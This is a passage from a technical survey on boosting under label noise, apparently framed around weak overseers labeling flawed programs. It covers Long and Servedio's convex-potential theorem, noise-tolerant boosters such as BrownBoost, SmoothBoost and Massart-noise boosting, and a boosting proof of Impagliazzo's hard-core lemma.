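| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

With 20% of the labels changed, a hundred rounds of boosting usually did worse than a single tree. Bagging did better than the single tree on seven of the nine data sets at that noise level and never did worse.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Dietterich chose these nine data sets because at least two of the methods already differed on them, and the statistical test finds a difference too easily. But neither weakness easily explains a change from five wins and no losses to no wins and six losses.

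Dietterich also measured how much weight the mislabeled examples received. In a data set called sick, 560 of the 2,800 training examples had changed labels. These soon held about half the total weight, so each counted four times as much on average as an example with its original label. The individual trees had error rates of around 45%, close to random guessing.

Dietterich suggests that bagging succeeds because each resample leaves out some of the mislabeled examples, so different trees fit different wrong labels and the vote can cancel many of the resulting errors. Dietterich did not test this explanation directly. If it is correct, bagging is protected from noisy labels because it does not concentrate on mistakes, although this is a disadvantage when the overseer has a blind spot.

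### Convex potentials

Long and Servedio (2010) showed in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that a large family of boosters can fail under random label noise, even with a gentler penalty than AdaBoost's exponential one.

Many boosters work like AdaBoost but replace its exponential penalty with some other function φ(z), where z = yf(x) is negative when the vote contradicts the recorded label. Long and Servedio call φ a convex potential if it meets these conditions:

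- It is convex, which means that its graph never bends downwards.
- It never increases as z increases.
- It is differentiable, and its slope changes continuously.
- Its slope at z = 0 is negative.
- It approaches zero as z grows.

An example's weight in the next round is proportional to the steepness of the penalty at its current z. Three well-known boosters fit the definition:

| Booster | Penalty φ(z) | Penalty at z = −5 | Steepness at z = −5 |
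|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | e^(−z) | 148 | 148 |
| LogitBoost | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| MadaBoost | 1 − z for z ≤ 0, e^(−z) for z > 0 | 6 | 1 |

LogitBoost and MadaBoost limit how much weight any single example can gain, and researchers proposed some boosters of this kind partly to cope with noise. But a convex penalty curve that slopes downwards at zero must rise at least as fast as a straight line as z becomes more negative. The penalty for confidently voting against a wrong label therefore has no upper limit, while a confident vote for a correct label can only reduce the penalty to zero.

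### The theorem

Long and Servedio proved that for every convex potential and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a simple data set that some weighted vote of the hypotheses classifies perfectly, but on which the vote that minimizes the total penalty under noise misclassifies half of the examples. Because a perfect vote exists, AdaBoost, for example, would learn the data perfectly from clean labels.

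More data would not help, because the booster in the proof already has the exact noisy distribution, in which each example has the wrong label a fraction η of the time and the correct label otherwise.

The data set contains only four examples, two of them identical, and there are only two hypotheses. Each hypothesis outputs a number from −1 to 1, whose sign is its verdict and whose size is its confidence. Suppose all four examples are flawed programs, so that the correct label is always +1, and let c be a small positive number. The two hypotheses give these outputs:

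| Example | Copies | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puller | 1 | c | 5c |
| Penalizer | 2 | c | −c |

h1 alone is right about all four programs, although it is barely confident about three of them. h2 is wrong about both penalizers.

### Why the minimizer loses the penalizers

The following calculation uses AdaBoost's penalty, 10% noise and c = 0.05. Let v be the vote for "flawed" on some program. The label is correct 90% of the time, so the expected penalty is

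0.9e^(−v) + 0.1e^v.

The first term falls as the vote becomes more confident, but the second term, from the wrong labels, rises. The sum is lowest at v = ½ ln 9, or about 1.10.

Without noise, the booster could keep increasing h1's weight. A weight of 100 would give the four programs votes of 100, 5, 5 and 5, with a total penalty of about 0.02. With noise, the same weight would produce a penalty of 0.1e^100 on the large-margin example alone. That example therefore keeps h1's weight close to 1.3, which leaves the other three programs with votes of only about 0.06.

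The booster can lower the penalty further by using h2. Each unit of weight on h2 adds 0.25 to the puller's vote, takes 0.05 from each penalizer's, and doesn't affect the large-margin example. The puller gains more than the two penalizers lose together, so the booster raises h2's weight until the drop in the puller's penalty no longer outweighs the rise in the penalizers'. At the minimum, h1 has a weight of 1.27 and h2 has 2.01.

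| Example | Vote with h1 alone | Penalty | Vote at the minimum | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1.28 | 0.610 | 1.27 | 0.608 |
| Puller | 0.06 | 0.951 | 0.57 | 0.687 |
| Each penalizer | 0.06 | 0.951 | −0.04 | 1.030 |
| Total for all four | | 3.46 | | 3.36 |

Both penalizers now have negative votes, so the combined rule narrowly misclassifies half of the flawed programs as sound. If h1 and h2 had equal weights, the penalizers would be exactly tied and the lowest possible total penalty would be 3.37, only slightly above the minimum. But the penalty depends on the votes rather than the number of mistakes, and the lower penalty on the puller outweighs the added penalty from two narrow mistakes.

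Long and Servedio prove the general case by varying c. They show that at some value of c, both conditions for a minimum hold and h2's weight is slightly larger than h1's. The proof uses only the properties that define a convex potential, so it applies to every such penalty.

The theorem is consistent with AdaBoost's guarantee, which assumes an edge that noise removes. On correctly labeled programs, h1 has an edge under any weights. On the noisy distribution, every program appears with both labels, like Shalev-Shwartz and Singer's contradictory pair, so under some weights no hypothesis has an edge. At the minimum in this example, neither h1 nor h2 has an edge under the booster's weights, so the booster cannot improve the vote.

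### Stopping early or limiting the votes

Two common remedies for overfitting are to stop boosting after a few rounds and to limit the total weight of the votes. Long and Servedio prove that neither gives convex potential boosters general protection against random label noise.

To show that early stopping doesn't help, they plot the four examples as points, with the outputs of h1 and h2 as coordinates, and rotate the points around the origin. The pair of weights that minimizes the penalty rotates with them. At a suitable angle, this pair lies on one of the axes, so a single hypothesis with the right weight minimizes the penalty. They then show that the booster chooses this hypothesis first, so it reaches the bad minimum after one round and no stopping time avoids it.

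The construction for limited votes uses two kinds of flawed program. Hypothesis h1 outputs 2c on the first kind, which is slightly more common, and −c on the second, while h2 does the reverse. Giving h1 and h2 equal weight would classify every program correctly. But if c is small enough compared with the limit, every permitted combined vote is close to zero. Any convex potential is almost a straight line over that range, so the booster gains about as much from strengthening a correct vote as from correcting a wrong one. It therefore gives all the weight to h1, which misclassifies the second kind, nearly half the data.

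Noise has little to do with this second failure. When the penalty is nearly straight, random flips only multiply the slope by 1 − 2η, which doesn't change which hypothesis is better. The same calculation gives the same result with clean labels. This part of the theorem is therefore better evidence against a limit fixed in advance than against boosting with noisy labels. Long and Servedio left open whether a limit that adapts to the data could help, though they suspected it could not.

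### A convex penalty that noise cannot affect

An exactly linear penalty has the same property at any scale. Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed one in 2015, φ(z) = 1 − z, and called it the unhinged loss. It falls outside the theorem because it becomes negative for large z instead of approaching zero. They proved that minimizing it with a limit on the norm of the weight vector gives the same classifier with or without random label noise.

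But the classifier may be bad in both cases. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives an example with clean labels and, again, only flawed programs. In one version, a quarter of the programs have hypothesis outputs of (1, 0), a quarter have about (0.05, 1), and half have (0.05, −0.1). h1 is right about all of them. The unhinged loss chooses weights proportional to the average of these outputs, roughly (0.29, 0.20). The last group then receives a vote of 0.05 × 0.29 − 0.1 × 0.20, or about −0.006, so the classifier gets half the programs wrong.

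The unhinged loss is a straight line, equally steep everywhere, so a booster that used it would never change the weights on the training examples. Long and Servedio point out that the weak learner could then return the same hypothesis in every round. The unhinged loss resists noise because it puts no extra weight on misclassified examples, but boosting depends on that extra weight. Long and Servedio also note that the unhinged loss often performs reasonably well on natural data, so their example shows what can go wrong rather than what usually happens.

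### Whether convexity is to blame

Many later papers summarized the 2010 theorem as "noise defeats convex boosters". In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argued that the failure comes from the restriction to linear votes, meaning weighted sums of the two hypotheses, rather than from convexity.

In the example with c = 0.05, the expected penalty on each program, taken alone, is lowest at a vote of 1.10, which is correct. The booster would therefore get every program right if it could choose each vote freely. But no weighted sum of h1 and h2 gives every program a vote of 1.10. The large-margin example requires a weight of 1.10 on h1. With that weight, h2 would need a weight of about 4.2 to give the puller a vote of 1.10, and about −20.9 to give the penalizers the same vote.

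Mansour and colleagues designed a booster that uses convex penalties and can build several kinds of model. When it built linear votes on the four-example data, it failed as the theorem predicts. When it built decision trees or nearest-neighbor classifiers, it found the best possible prediction at every noise rate they tested. They also proved that linear votes can still fail when the penalty treats false positives and false negatives differently, and that enough noise can then make them worse than a coin flip.

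However, this data set is a very easy test for trees. Every correct label is positive, so a tree with no splits that labels every program positive is already right. That tree would be useless on data with as many sound programs as flawed ones.

Their more general argument is about the share of flawed programs in a leaf, which is a group of programs that a tree gives the same answer. If the true share is p, noise makes it appear to be η + (1 − 2η)p, which is above one half exactly when p is. With 10% noise, a leaf where 80% of the programs are flawed appears to have 74%, so the majority answer stays the same. But this assumes that the tree learns from the whole distribution. In a finite sample, a leaf with a single training example gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

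Dietterich's results show why this assumption matters. AdaBoost with full decision trees did worse than a single tree on six of nine data sets at the highest noise level. The four-example construction doesn't explain that result, because real trees can also fit wrong labels one by one. Richer hypotheses avoid the failure in the theorem, but AdaBoost may still put more and more weight on mislabeled examples.

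The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Long and Servedio wrote in 2010 that a booster with no restriction on its votes could give every program the same low confidence, so that every error would incur the same small penalty. Mansour, Nock and Williamson accept that one can't reasonably insist on both a linear vote and a convex penalty when the data may be corrupted. But in the published version of their paper, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), they maintain that neither losses nor algorithms are to blame. The four-example failure seems to need both the convex penalty, which punishes confident votes heavily under noise, and the linear vote, which prevents the booster from lowering its confidence on one program without affecting the others.

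### How small the edge must be

The theorem holds at every noise rate because the data set may depend on the rate, but the construction works only if the hypotheses are weak enough. With AdaBoost's penalty and 10% noise, the minimizer misclassifies the penalizers only if c is below about 0.074. At c = 0.1, it classifies all four programs correctly. The threshold falls to about 0.050 at 1% noise and about 0.024 at 0.01% noise. Cutting the noise rate by a factor of a thousand lowers the threshold by only a factor of about three, because the best vote on the large-margin example grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong labels.

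Experiments with ordinary yes-or-no hypotheses show a similar dependence on the edge. Long and Servedio built data sets of 4,000 examples, with both labels equally likely. Each example had 21 features, and each feature served as a hypothesis. A majority vote of the features always gave the correct label. After 100 rounds with 10% noise, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

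Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, varied how many of the 21 features were right about the difficult examples. The table shows AdaBoost's error on new examples, measured against the true labels:

| Noise rate | 11 of 21 features right | 13 of 21 features right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 2% |
| 20% | 23% | 6% |
| 30% | 24% | 12% |

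With 11 features right, the weak learner is guaranteed an edge of only 2.4% on weightings of the clean examples, and 10% noise did almost as much damage as 30%. With 13 right, the guarantee is 11.9%, and AdaBoost tolerated 10% noise fairly well. LogitBoost's results were similar, but boosters with non-convex penalties had much lower error with 11 features right.

The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that a convex booster over linear votes will tolerate some fixed noise rate, however small the edge. It doesn't rule out a guarantee in which the tolerated rate depends on the edge. Long and Servedio note that some boosters can tolerate even maliciously chosen errors at rates that depend on the edge, and that others that don't use convex potentials can tolerate random noise at any rate below one half.

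This is a serious limitation for boosting weak overseers, because wrong labels do the most damage when the edge is small, which is also when boosting is most attractive. Assuming that labels are flipped at random is also optimistic. A human expert who labels the training programs may misjudge the same kind of program every time, and then most labels for that kind will be wrong, however much data the booster receives.

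## Boosting algorithms that tolerate noise, and what they cost

AdaBoost keeps adding weight to any example that its hypotheses repeatedly get wrong, so a booster that tolerates noise has to limit this at some point. Researchers have found several ways to do so, but each has a drawback, because the booster can't distinguish a mislabeled program from a correctly labeled program in a blind spot.

### Giving up on hopeless examples

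Freund's boost-by-majority predates AdaBoost, but it already stops trying to fit some examples. The user specifies γ and the number of rounds in advance, and every hypothesis gets an equal vote. Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, proved that the algorithm combines the smallest possible number of hypotheses.

Since the number of remaining votes is fixed, the booster can calculate how much the next vote matters for each example. It assumes that each remaining hypothesis will be right about the example with probability 1/2 + γ, independently of the others. The example's penalty is then the probability that the final majority will get it wrong. Its weight is the amount by which the next vote could change that probability, which equals the chance that the next vote will be decisive.

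Suppose ten of 21 rounds are over and γ is 0.1. The table compares the weights with AdaBoost's, assuming each hypothesis so far had a weighted error of 40%. An example that five of the ten hypotheses got right has a weight of 1.

| Hypotheses right so far, out of 10 | AdaBoost | Boost-by-majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

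If all ten hypotheses so far got an example wrong, the final vote will be right only if all eleven remaining hypotheses get it right. The probability of that is 0.4%, so boost-by-majority gives the example almost no weight, while AdaBoost gives it more weight than any other.

*An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm* (Freund, 2001) removes the need to know γ by letting each round make an infinitesimally small contribution. The equations for Brownian motion describe the resulting algorithm, so Freund called it BrownBoost. In each round, the booster solves two equations to find the size of the new vote and how far to advance a clock that runs from 0 to 1. One method of solving them provably runs in polynomial time, but a faster one has no such proof.

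BrownBoost's penalty levels off for badly misclassified examples, so it is not convex and Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply. But the user must choose ε, the share of examples that the final classifier may get wrong.

Cheamanunkul and colleagues tested BrownBoost and a later variant, RobustBoost, on the artificial data where AdaBoost had failed. In the harder version of the data, noise had raised AdaBoost's error to about 23%. BrownBoost's error was 0% with 10% noise, 3% with 20% and 9% with 30%. RobustBoost's error at the same noise levels was 1%, 5% and 12%.

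These results depend heavily on ε. With 20% noise, both algorithms misclassified 34% of the training examples, measured against the true labels, when ε was 18%, and none when it was 22%. A user who slightly underestimates the noise therefore loses most of the benefit. Cheamanunkul and colleagues dealt with this by starting ε at zero and raising it whenever the clock stopped advancing. The error rates in the previous paragraph come from that method.

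The gains on real data were much smaller. On a set of satellite images with 20% noise and 1,126 training examples, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.946 for AdaBoost, 0.961 for BrownBoost and 0.966 for RobustBoost. With clean labels and four times as many examples, AdaBoost was slightly ahead, at 0.983 against 0.977 for BrownBoost and 0.976 for RobustBoost. The paper reports that the non-convex boosters beat its version of LogitBoost in every setting, but in its table LogitBoost also scored 0.983 on the larger, clean set, ahead of both.

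Giving up on examples can be a serious problem when the overseer has a blind spot, because the blind spot may go uncorrected. Cheamanunkul and colleagues recommend setting ε a little above the noise rate. If 10% of labels are wrong and ε is 12%, the booster can give up on all the mislabeled programs and also on a blind spot that covers 2% of programs.

### Capping the weight of every example

Smooth boosting keeps trying to classify every example correctly, but never raises an example's weight above a fixed multiple of its original value. *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) gives the example of a weak learner that works as long as no more than 10% of its data is bad. If 1% of the training examples are bad and the booster caps weights at ten times their original values, bad examples can never make up more than 10% of the total weight, so the weak learner keeps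 its edge. With a cap of twenty, they could reach 20%. The argument holds even if an adversary chose the errors and altered the programs as well as the labels.

Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, gives each example a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 while the hypotheses so far fall short of a target margin on the example, and shrinks as they exceed it. Each example's weight is its score divided by the total score. The algorithm stops when the average score falls below κ (kappa), a threshold the user chooses. Until then, the total score is at least κ times the number of examples, so no weight can exceed 1/κ times its original value. When the algorithm stops, every misclassified example still has a score of 1, so the final vote misclassifies less than a fraction κ of the training set.

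The same number therefore sets both the cap and the guaranteed error. With a cap of ten, SmoothBoost guarantees only 90% accuracy on the training set. Guaranteeing 99% would require raising the cap to a hundred, and then the 1% of bad examples could receive all the weight.

Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose an overseer is right about everything outside a blind spot that covers 4% of programs. With a cap of ten, the booster can give the blind spot at most 40% of the weight, so the overseer is still at least 60% accurate on the reweighted programs. A weak learner with an edge of 0.1 may therefore return this overseer in every round, and the blind spot will remain. Lowering the cap helps the booster tolerate more noise but leaves larger blind spots. Servedio proves with a different argument that no booster can guarantee the same error with a cap lower than SmoothBoost's by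 more than a constant factor.

SmoothBoost also needs more rounds. With an edge of 0.1, it is guaranteed to bring training error below 10% within 2,108 rounds, compared with 116 for AdaBoost. For training error below 1%, the limits are 21,081 and 231 rounds.

In return, the weak learner needs an edge only on smooth distributions. This is a much weaker assumption than needing an edge on every distribution, because the booster never requires a rule that works on just a handful of strange cases. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024), in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, point out that for some classes of rules, researchers know of weak learners for smooth distributions but not for all distributions. One example is the class of rules that answer 1 when all the conditions on at least one of several lists hold.

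### How much data smooth boosting needs

Blanc and colleagues also worked out how much more data this relaxation can require. Suppose a weak learner needs m examples to get an edge of γ on any smooth distribution. They proved that for some classes, reaching 99% accuracy then takes about m/γ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing time. If the weak learner has its edge on every distribution, about m/γ examples are enough. With m at 1,000 and γ at 0.01, the first case takes 10 million examples and the second takes 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

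The smaller figure follows from a short argument about the VC dimension. The argument uses a distribution that puts equal weight on d programs, which the rules in the class can label in every possible way, and no weight on any others. A learner that has seen m of the d programs has no information about the labels of the rest, so its average accuracy over all possible labelings is at most 1/2 + m/(2d). To have an edge of γ, it needs d ≤ m/(2γ). The VC dimension of the class is therefore at most m/(2γ), and the number of examples needed for 99% accuracy grows in proportion to the VC dimension. The argument does not work for smooth boosting, because a smooth distribution can't put all its weight on d programs when many more exist.

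This difference matters less in practice, because the method that needs only m/γ examples takes too long to run. All known efficient boosters, smooth or not, need about m/γ². Whether an efficient booster can do better on arbitrary distributions is an open question. For now, replacing AdaBoost with a smooth booster gives up a guarantee that no efficient algorithm has achieved.

### Random flips and rare flaws

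The accuracy a booster can reach depends on the kind of noise. Kalai and Servedio (2005), in *Boosting in the presence of noise*, studied random classification noise. Their booster builds a branching program, a kind of decision tree whose branches can rejoin. It runs the weak learner on a group of the programs being classified, reweighted so that flawed and sound ones count equally, and splits the group according to the resulting hypothesis. It repeats this on the new groups and merges those with similar shares of flawed programs, which keeps the tree from growing too large. A wrong label has little influence because an example's weight depends on its group, not on how often earlier hypotheses contradicted its label.

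This booster can get its error against the true labels as close to the noise rate η as desired. Kalai and Servedio proved that no efficient booster can guarantee an error below η if it uses the weak learner as a black box, running it without inspecting how it works. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The difficulty arises when flaws are rarer than labeling errors. Suppose 5% of programs are flawed and 10% of labels are wrong. Then 4.5% of all programs are flawed and labeled "flawed", while 9.5% are sound but labeled "flawed". A weak learner can answer "sound" every time and be right more than half the time, unless the booster finds a distribution on which about half the programs are flawed. The labels don't let the booster find one, because only about a third of the programs labeled "flawed" really are.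 The booster could put all the weight on a few programs, half of which might happen to be flawed, but the weak learner in the proof then memorizes the most common label for each of those programs, which gives the booster no new information. The resulting rule is 95% accurate but never reports a flaw.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient learning algorithms can be modified to reach any accuracy despite random label flips. The limit at η therefore comes from the black-box weak learner rather than from the data. Kalai and Servedio also show how to avoid this limit, with a booster that can reach any accuracy if each hypothesis's covariance with the true labels is above some fixed positive number. Each hypothesis must then answer "flawed" more often for flawed programs than for sound ones, so one that always answers "sound" no longer qualifies.

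### Flip rates that vary from program to program

Labeling errors are rarely spread so evenly. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten "e", which people mistake for an "a" more often when it is cursive. Under Massart noise, each example has its own flip probability. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, and an adversary may have chosen them. But none exceeds a bound η below one half, so the correct label is still more likely than the wrong one for every program.

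Uniform noise never changes which of two hypotheses looks better, because it shrinks every edge by the same factor. Massart noise can.

Capping the weights doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a program's label is wrong 20% of the time, and the vote so far classifies the program correctly by a wide margin. The booster lowers the weight of the correctly labeled copies, say to a tenth, and leaves the wrongly labeled copies at full weight. The two groups then weigh 0.08 and 0.20, so 71% of the program's weight has the wrong label. No copy exceeds its original weight, but the flip rate is now above one half, so the weak learner's guarantee no longer applies.

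The booster of Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore withholds a program from the weak learner, whatever its label, once the vote on it becomes too confident. With η at 20%, the limit is reached when correctly labeled copies fall to a quarter of their original weight, because 80% × 1/4 equals the 20% that are mislabeled. In practice the booster stops slightly earlier, to keep the flip rate below one half. It then checks how often the vote disagrees with the recorded labels on the withheld programs. If they disagree noticeably more than 20% of the time, the vote is overconfident, and the booster weakens it until the weak learner can train on those programs again.

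The final rule disagrees with the recorded labels on at most slightly more than a fraction η of examples. Its error against the true labels can be slightly above η/(1 − η), which is 25% when η is 20%.

This guarantee is weak if only a few programs have unreliable labels, because it depends on the highest flip rate rather than the average. But Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no efficient black-box booster can do substantially better, even when very few programs have noisy labels, again assuming one-way functions exist. Suppose 20% of programs are flawed. The booster must give flawed and sound programs equal total weight, for instance by counting "sound" labels a quarter as much as "flawed" ones, or the weak learner can simply call every program sound. But a few sound programs, which the booster can't identify, have labels that are wrong 20% of the time. After the reweighting, wrong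 labels carry half the weight on those programs. The weak learner then isn't guaranteed to beat chance, and the booster is left with a rule that misjudges 20% of programs.

### When no rule fits the labels

Agnostic learning assumes nothing about where the labels come from. *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning* (2008) explains that the goal must then be more modest, since nobody can learn pure noise. The learner only has to come close to the error of the best rule in some class.

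*Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (Feldman, 2009) presents a booster for this setting that changes the labels rather than the weights. It keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every program, starting at 0, and randomizes some labels before each round. If the score fully agrees with a program's label, the booster replaces the label with a coin flip. If the score fully disagrees, the booster keeps the label, and if the score is 0, it keeps the label with probability 75%. The weak learner can then get an edge only from what the scores don't yet capture. The booster adds γ times the new hypothesis to the scores and clips them to the range from −1 to 1.

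The proof tracks the average squared distance between the scores and the labels, which is at most 1 at the start. Each new hypothesis lowers this distance by at least 3γ², so with an edge γ of 0.1 there can be at most 33 such updates. The booster also tests whether reversing its current rule would have an edge on the altered labels. If so, the scores are too extreme, and the booster moves them back towards zero. Kalai and Kanade independently found a similar algorithm, based on smooth versions of AdaBoost, at about the same time.

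Since the mix of programs never changes, the weak learner needs an edge on only one distribution. This doesn't contradict the result that monotone functions are weakly but not strongly learnable when all strings are equally likely, because Feldman's weak learner must find an edge whenever some rule in the class has a large enough one, whatever the labels are. The three simple rules that work for monotone functions don't guarantee this, and after one round of randomizing, the labels no longer come from a monotone function.

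Feldman thus replaces the assumption about every distribution with one about every labeling, which is often harder to satisfy. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that even weak agnostic learning is computationally intractable for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

### Errors in an overseer's labels

Random classification noise is a poor model of an overseer's labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite earlier observations that flip rates in human annotation are not uniform, and the language model that repeated the same wrong moves in Checkers Jumping did not err uniformly either. Massart noise is more realistic, but it requires the overseer to be right more often than not about every program. An overseer that is usually wrong about even a few programs fails this requirement, no matter how high its average accuracy is.

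The error that boosting can guarantee depends heavily on where the wrong labels fall. Suppose 4% of an overseer's labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, Kalai and Servedio's booster can bring the error close to 4%. If they all fall on the hardest tenth of programs, 40% of the labels there are wrong. The noise bound is then 40%, and under the guarantee for Massart noise the final rule may disagree with about 40% of all labels.

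The weak learner's task also becomes harder. In later rounds, a booster trains mostly on hard programs, so the noise rate among those programs matters more than the average rate across all programs. The table shows how label noise affects a hypothesis that classifies 60% of the hard programs correctly, if its mistakes are unrelated to the labeling errors. The last column gives the error rate after five independent labelers vote on each program.

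| Wrong labels among hard programs | Apparent accuracy of the hypothesis | Wrong labels after a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 59.2% | 0.06% |
| 40% | 52% | 32% |
| 60% | 48% | 68% |

At 40% label noise, a good hypothesis's apparent edge over chance is less than a quarter of what it is at 4%, and detecting it takes about 21 times as many labels. At 60%, the good hypothesis looks worse than chance, and collecting more labels only makes that wrong conclusion look more certain.

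Concentrated errors are also easier to learn. Randomly flipped labels have no pattern, so a simple rule can't reproduce many of them. But if an overseer usually passes a certain kind of flawed program as sound, a weak hypothesis can get an edge by doing the same, and the booster will count this as progress. Agnostic boosting has guarantees even in this case, but they measure error against the recorded labels, so a rule that matched the overseer on every program, mistakes included, would have zero error.

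Disagreement between labelers does not reveal this kind of error. Two labelers who each err on a random 10% of programs disagree about 18% of the time. Suppose instead that both are always wrong on the same 10% of programs, and each errs at random on 11.3% of the rest. They still disagree about 18% of the time, but each is wrong on about 20% of programs. Distinguishing the two cases requires correct answers from a better source, at least for a sample of programs that includes the hard ones.

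## The hard-core lemma and the inputs on which boosting fails

Boosting can fail even when every label is correct, because the weak learner may have no hypothesis left that beats chance on the current weights. The hard-core lemma, a complexity theory result that Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995, describes the inputs where this happens. If every rule of a given size is somewhat inaccurate, there is one large set of inputs on which all somewhat smaller rules do hardly better than guessing.

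### Mildly hard functions

The lemma measures the size of a rule by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it. The circuit takes a string of n bits and outputs one bit. A program can be written as such a string and the verdict "flawed" or "sound" as one bit, so the correct answers form a function f from strings to bits. This function is mildly hard for size s if every circuit with at most s gates is wrong on at least a fraction δ of all inputs. If δ is 0.1, no such circuit is more than 90% accurate.

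A function is hard only for circuits up to some size, because a large enough circuit can store the whole table of correct answers. Blanc and colleagues cite a 1958 result that on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates are enough to compute any function of n bits.

Finding a hard set for a single circuit is easy. Suppose a circuit errs on 10% of inputs. Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, combines those inputs with an equal number that the circuit gets right. The resulting set has 20% of all inputs, and the circuit is right on exactly half of it. But another circuit may err on a different 10% and be right on nearly all of this set. The circuits' errors might be spread so evenly that no set is hard for all of them.

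Impagliazzo showed that the errors of circuits somewhat smaller than s can't be spread evenly across inputs. If they were, most of the circuits would be right on each input, and a majority vote among them would be right on almost all inputs. The vote is itself a circuit, and it would be more accurate than is possible for a mildly hard function.

### The lemma and its parameters

Kumar gives the version that loses the least circuit size. Suppose every circuit of size s errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs, and choose an edge γ. Then there is a set H, containing a share of all inputs at least proportional to δ, such that

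accuracy on H ≤ 1/2 + γ for every circuit of size up to the order of sγ²/log(1/δ).

The same H works for all of these circuits. It is called a hard-core set.

Impagliazzo's original set contained a fraction δ of the inputs. Thomas Holenstein raised this to 2δ in 2005, although his proof guarantees hardness only against smaller circuits than Impagliazzo's does. No general guarantee can exceed 2δ, because if some small circuit errs on only 10% of inputs, it is right on most of any set containing much more than 20% of all inputs. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) notes the converse of the lemma. If a fifth of all inputs form a hard-core set, every small circuit errs on nearly half of that fifth, and therefore on nearly 10% of all inputs.

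### A proof by boosting

Schapire had already used boosting to show that a function too hard for small circuits to compute exactly has some distribution on which they hardly beat guessing. That distribution might put all its weight on a few inputs. The proof needs a smooth booster, which caps the weight of every input, to get a large set of hard inputs. Klivans and Servedio showed in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* that Impagliazzo's own construction was already a smooth booster.

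The proof assumes that the lemma is false and derives a contradiction. Suppose that for every weighting spread over enough inputs, some circuit of size s′ has an edge of γ. Barak, Hardt and Kale, in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*, combine these circuits as follows:

1. Give every input a weight of δ.
2. Find a circuit of size s′ that is right on at least 1/2 + γ of the total weight.
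3. Multiply the weight of every input that this circuit gets right by 1 − γ.
4. Scale all the weights up by a common factor until their average is δ again, capping each at 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 4 ln(1/δ)/γ² + 1 circuits, and take their majority vote.

No weight exceeds 1 and the average weight is δ, so no input counts more than 1/δ times as much as it did at the start. The assumption therefore applies in every round.

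To see why the vote is accurate, let E be the set of inputs it gets wrong, and let δ be the fraction of all inputs that are in E. Barak and colleagues compare the booster's weights with a target weighting that gives weight 1 to every input in E and 0 to all others. They measure how much the two weightings differ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which starts at ln(1/δ) for each input in E.

The majority is wrong on E, so at most half of the circuits are right about any input there. But under the booster's weights, each circuit is right on at least 1/2 + γ. Step 3 therefore lowers the weights outside E more than those inside it, on average, and moves the booster's weights towards the target. Step 4 then moves to the nearest weighting with an average of at least δ. The target has that average too, so this move can't increase the distance to it. (Barak and colleagues compute this step only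 approximately, and the constant 4 leaves room for the approximation.) The distance falls by at least γ²/4 per round on average, but it can't fall below zero. After 4 ln(1/δ)/γ² rounds no distance remains, so E must contain less than a fraction δ of the inputs.

With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.1, this takes 1,843 circuits. If each has 1,000 gates, the combined circuit has fewer than two million, including the gates that count the votes. So if no circuit of two million gates can reach 99% accuracy, there must be a weighting that gives no input more than a hundred times its normal share and on which every circuit of 1,000 gates is less than 60% accurate.

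The last step turns this weighting into a set H by including each input with probability equal to its weight. For long enough strings, there are so many more inputs than small circuits that some choice of H has about the right size and every small circuit is about as accurate on H as it is under the weighting.

The number of rounds determines how much circuit size the lemma loses. Impagliazzo's booster gives an input full weight while the vote is tied or wrong, and lowers the weight to zero as the correct votes' lead grows to 1/(γδ). It takes on the order of 1/(γδ)² rounds (Rubinfeld and Forbes 2012, *Lecture 21*), or about a million in the example, ignoring constant factors. Klivans and Servedio reduced the loss by using boosters that need fewer rounds.

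Barak and colleagues also prove a version of the lemma for learning procedures. If an efficient procedure can find, for each weighting that is spread widely enough, a small circuit with an edge on it, then another efficient procedure can find the accurate vote. This version is closer to actual boosting, where a good rule is useful only if the weak learner can find it.

### Nisan's proof

Impagliazzo's paper also includes a shorter proof by Noam Nisan that uses a game. One player picks a set containing a fraction δ of the inputs, the other picks a circuit of size s′, and the score is the circuit's accuracy on the set. By the minimax theorem, at least one player has a good random strategy.

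Suppose first that the player who picks sets has a randomized strategy that keeps every circuit's expected accuracy at or below 1/2 + γ. Drawing a set from this strategy, and then a random input from that set, gives the hard-core weighting, in which no input has more than 1/δ times its normal weight.

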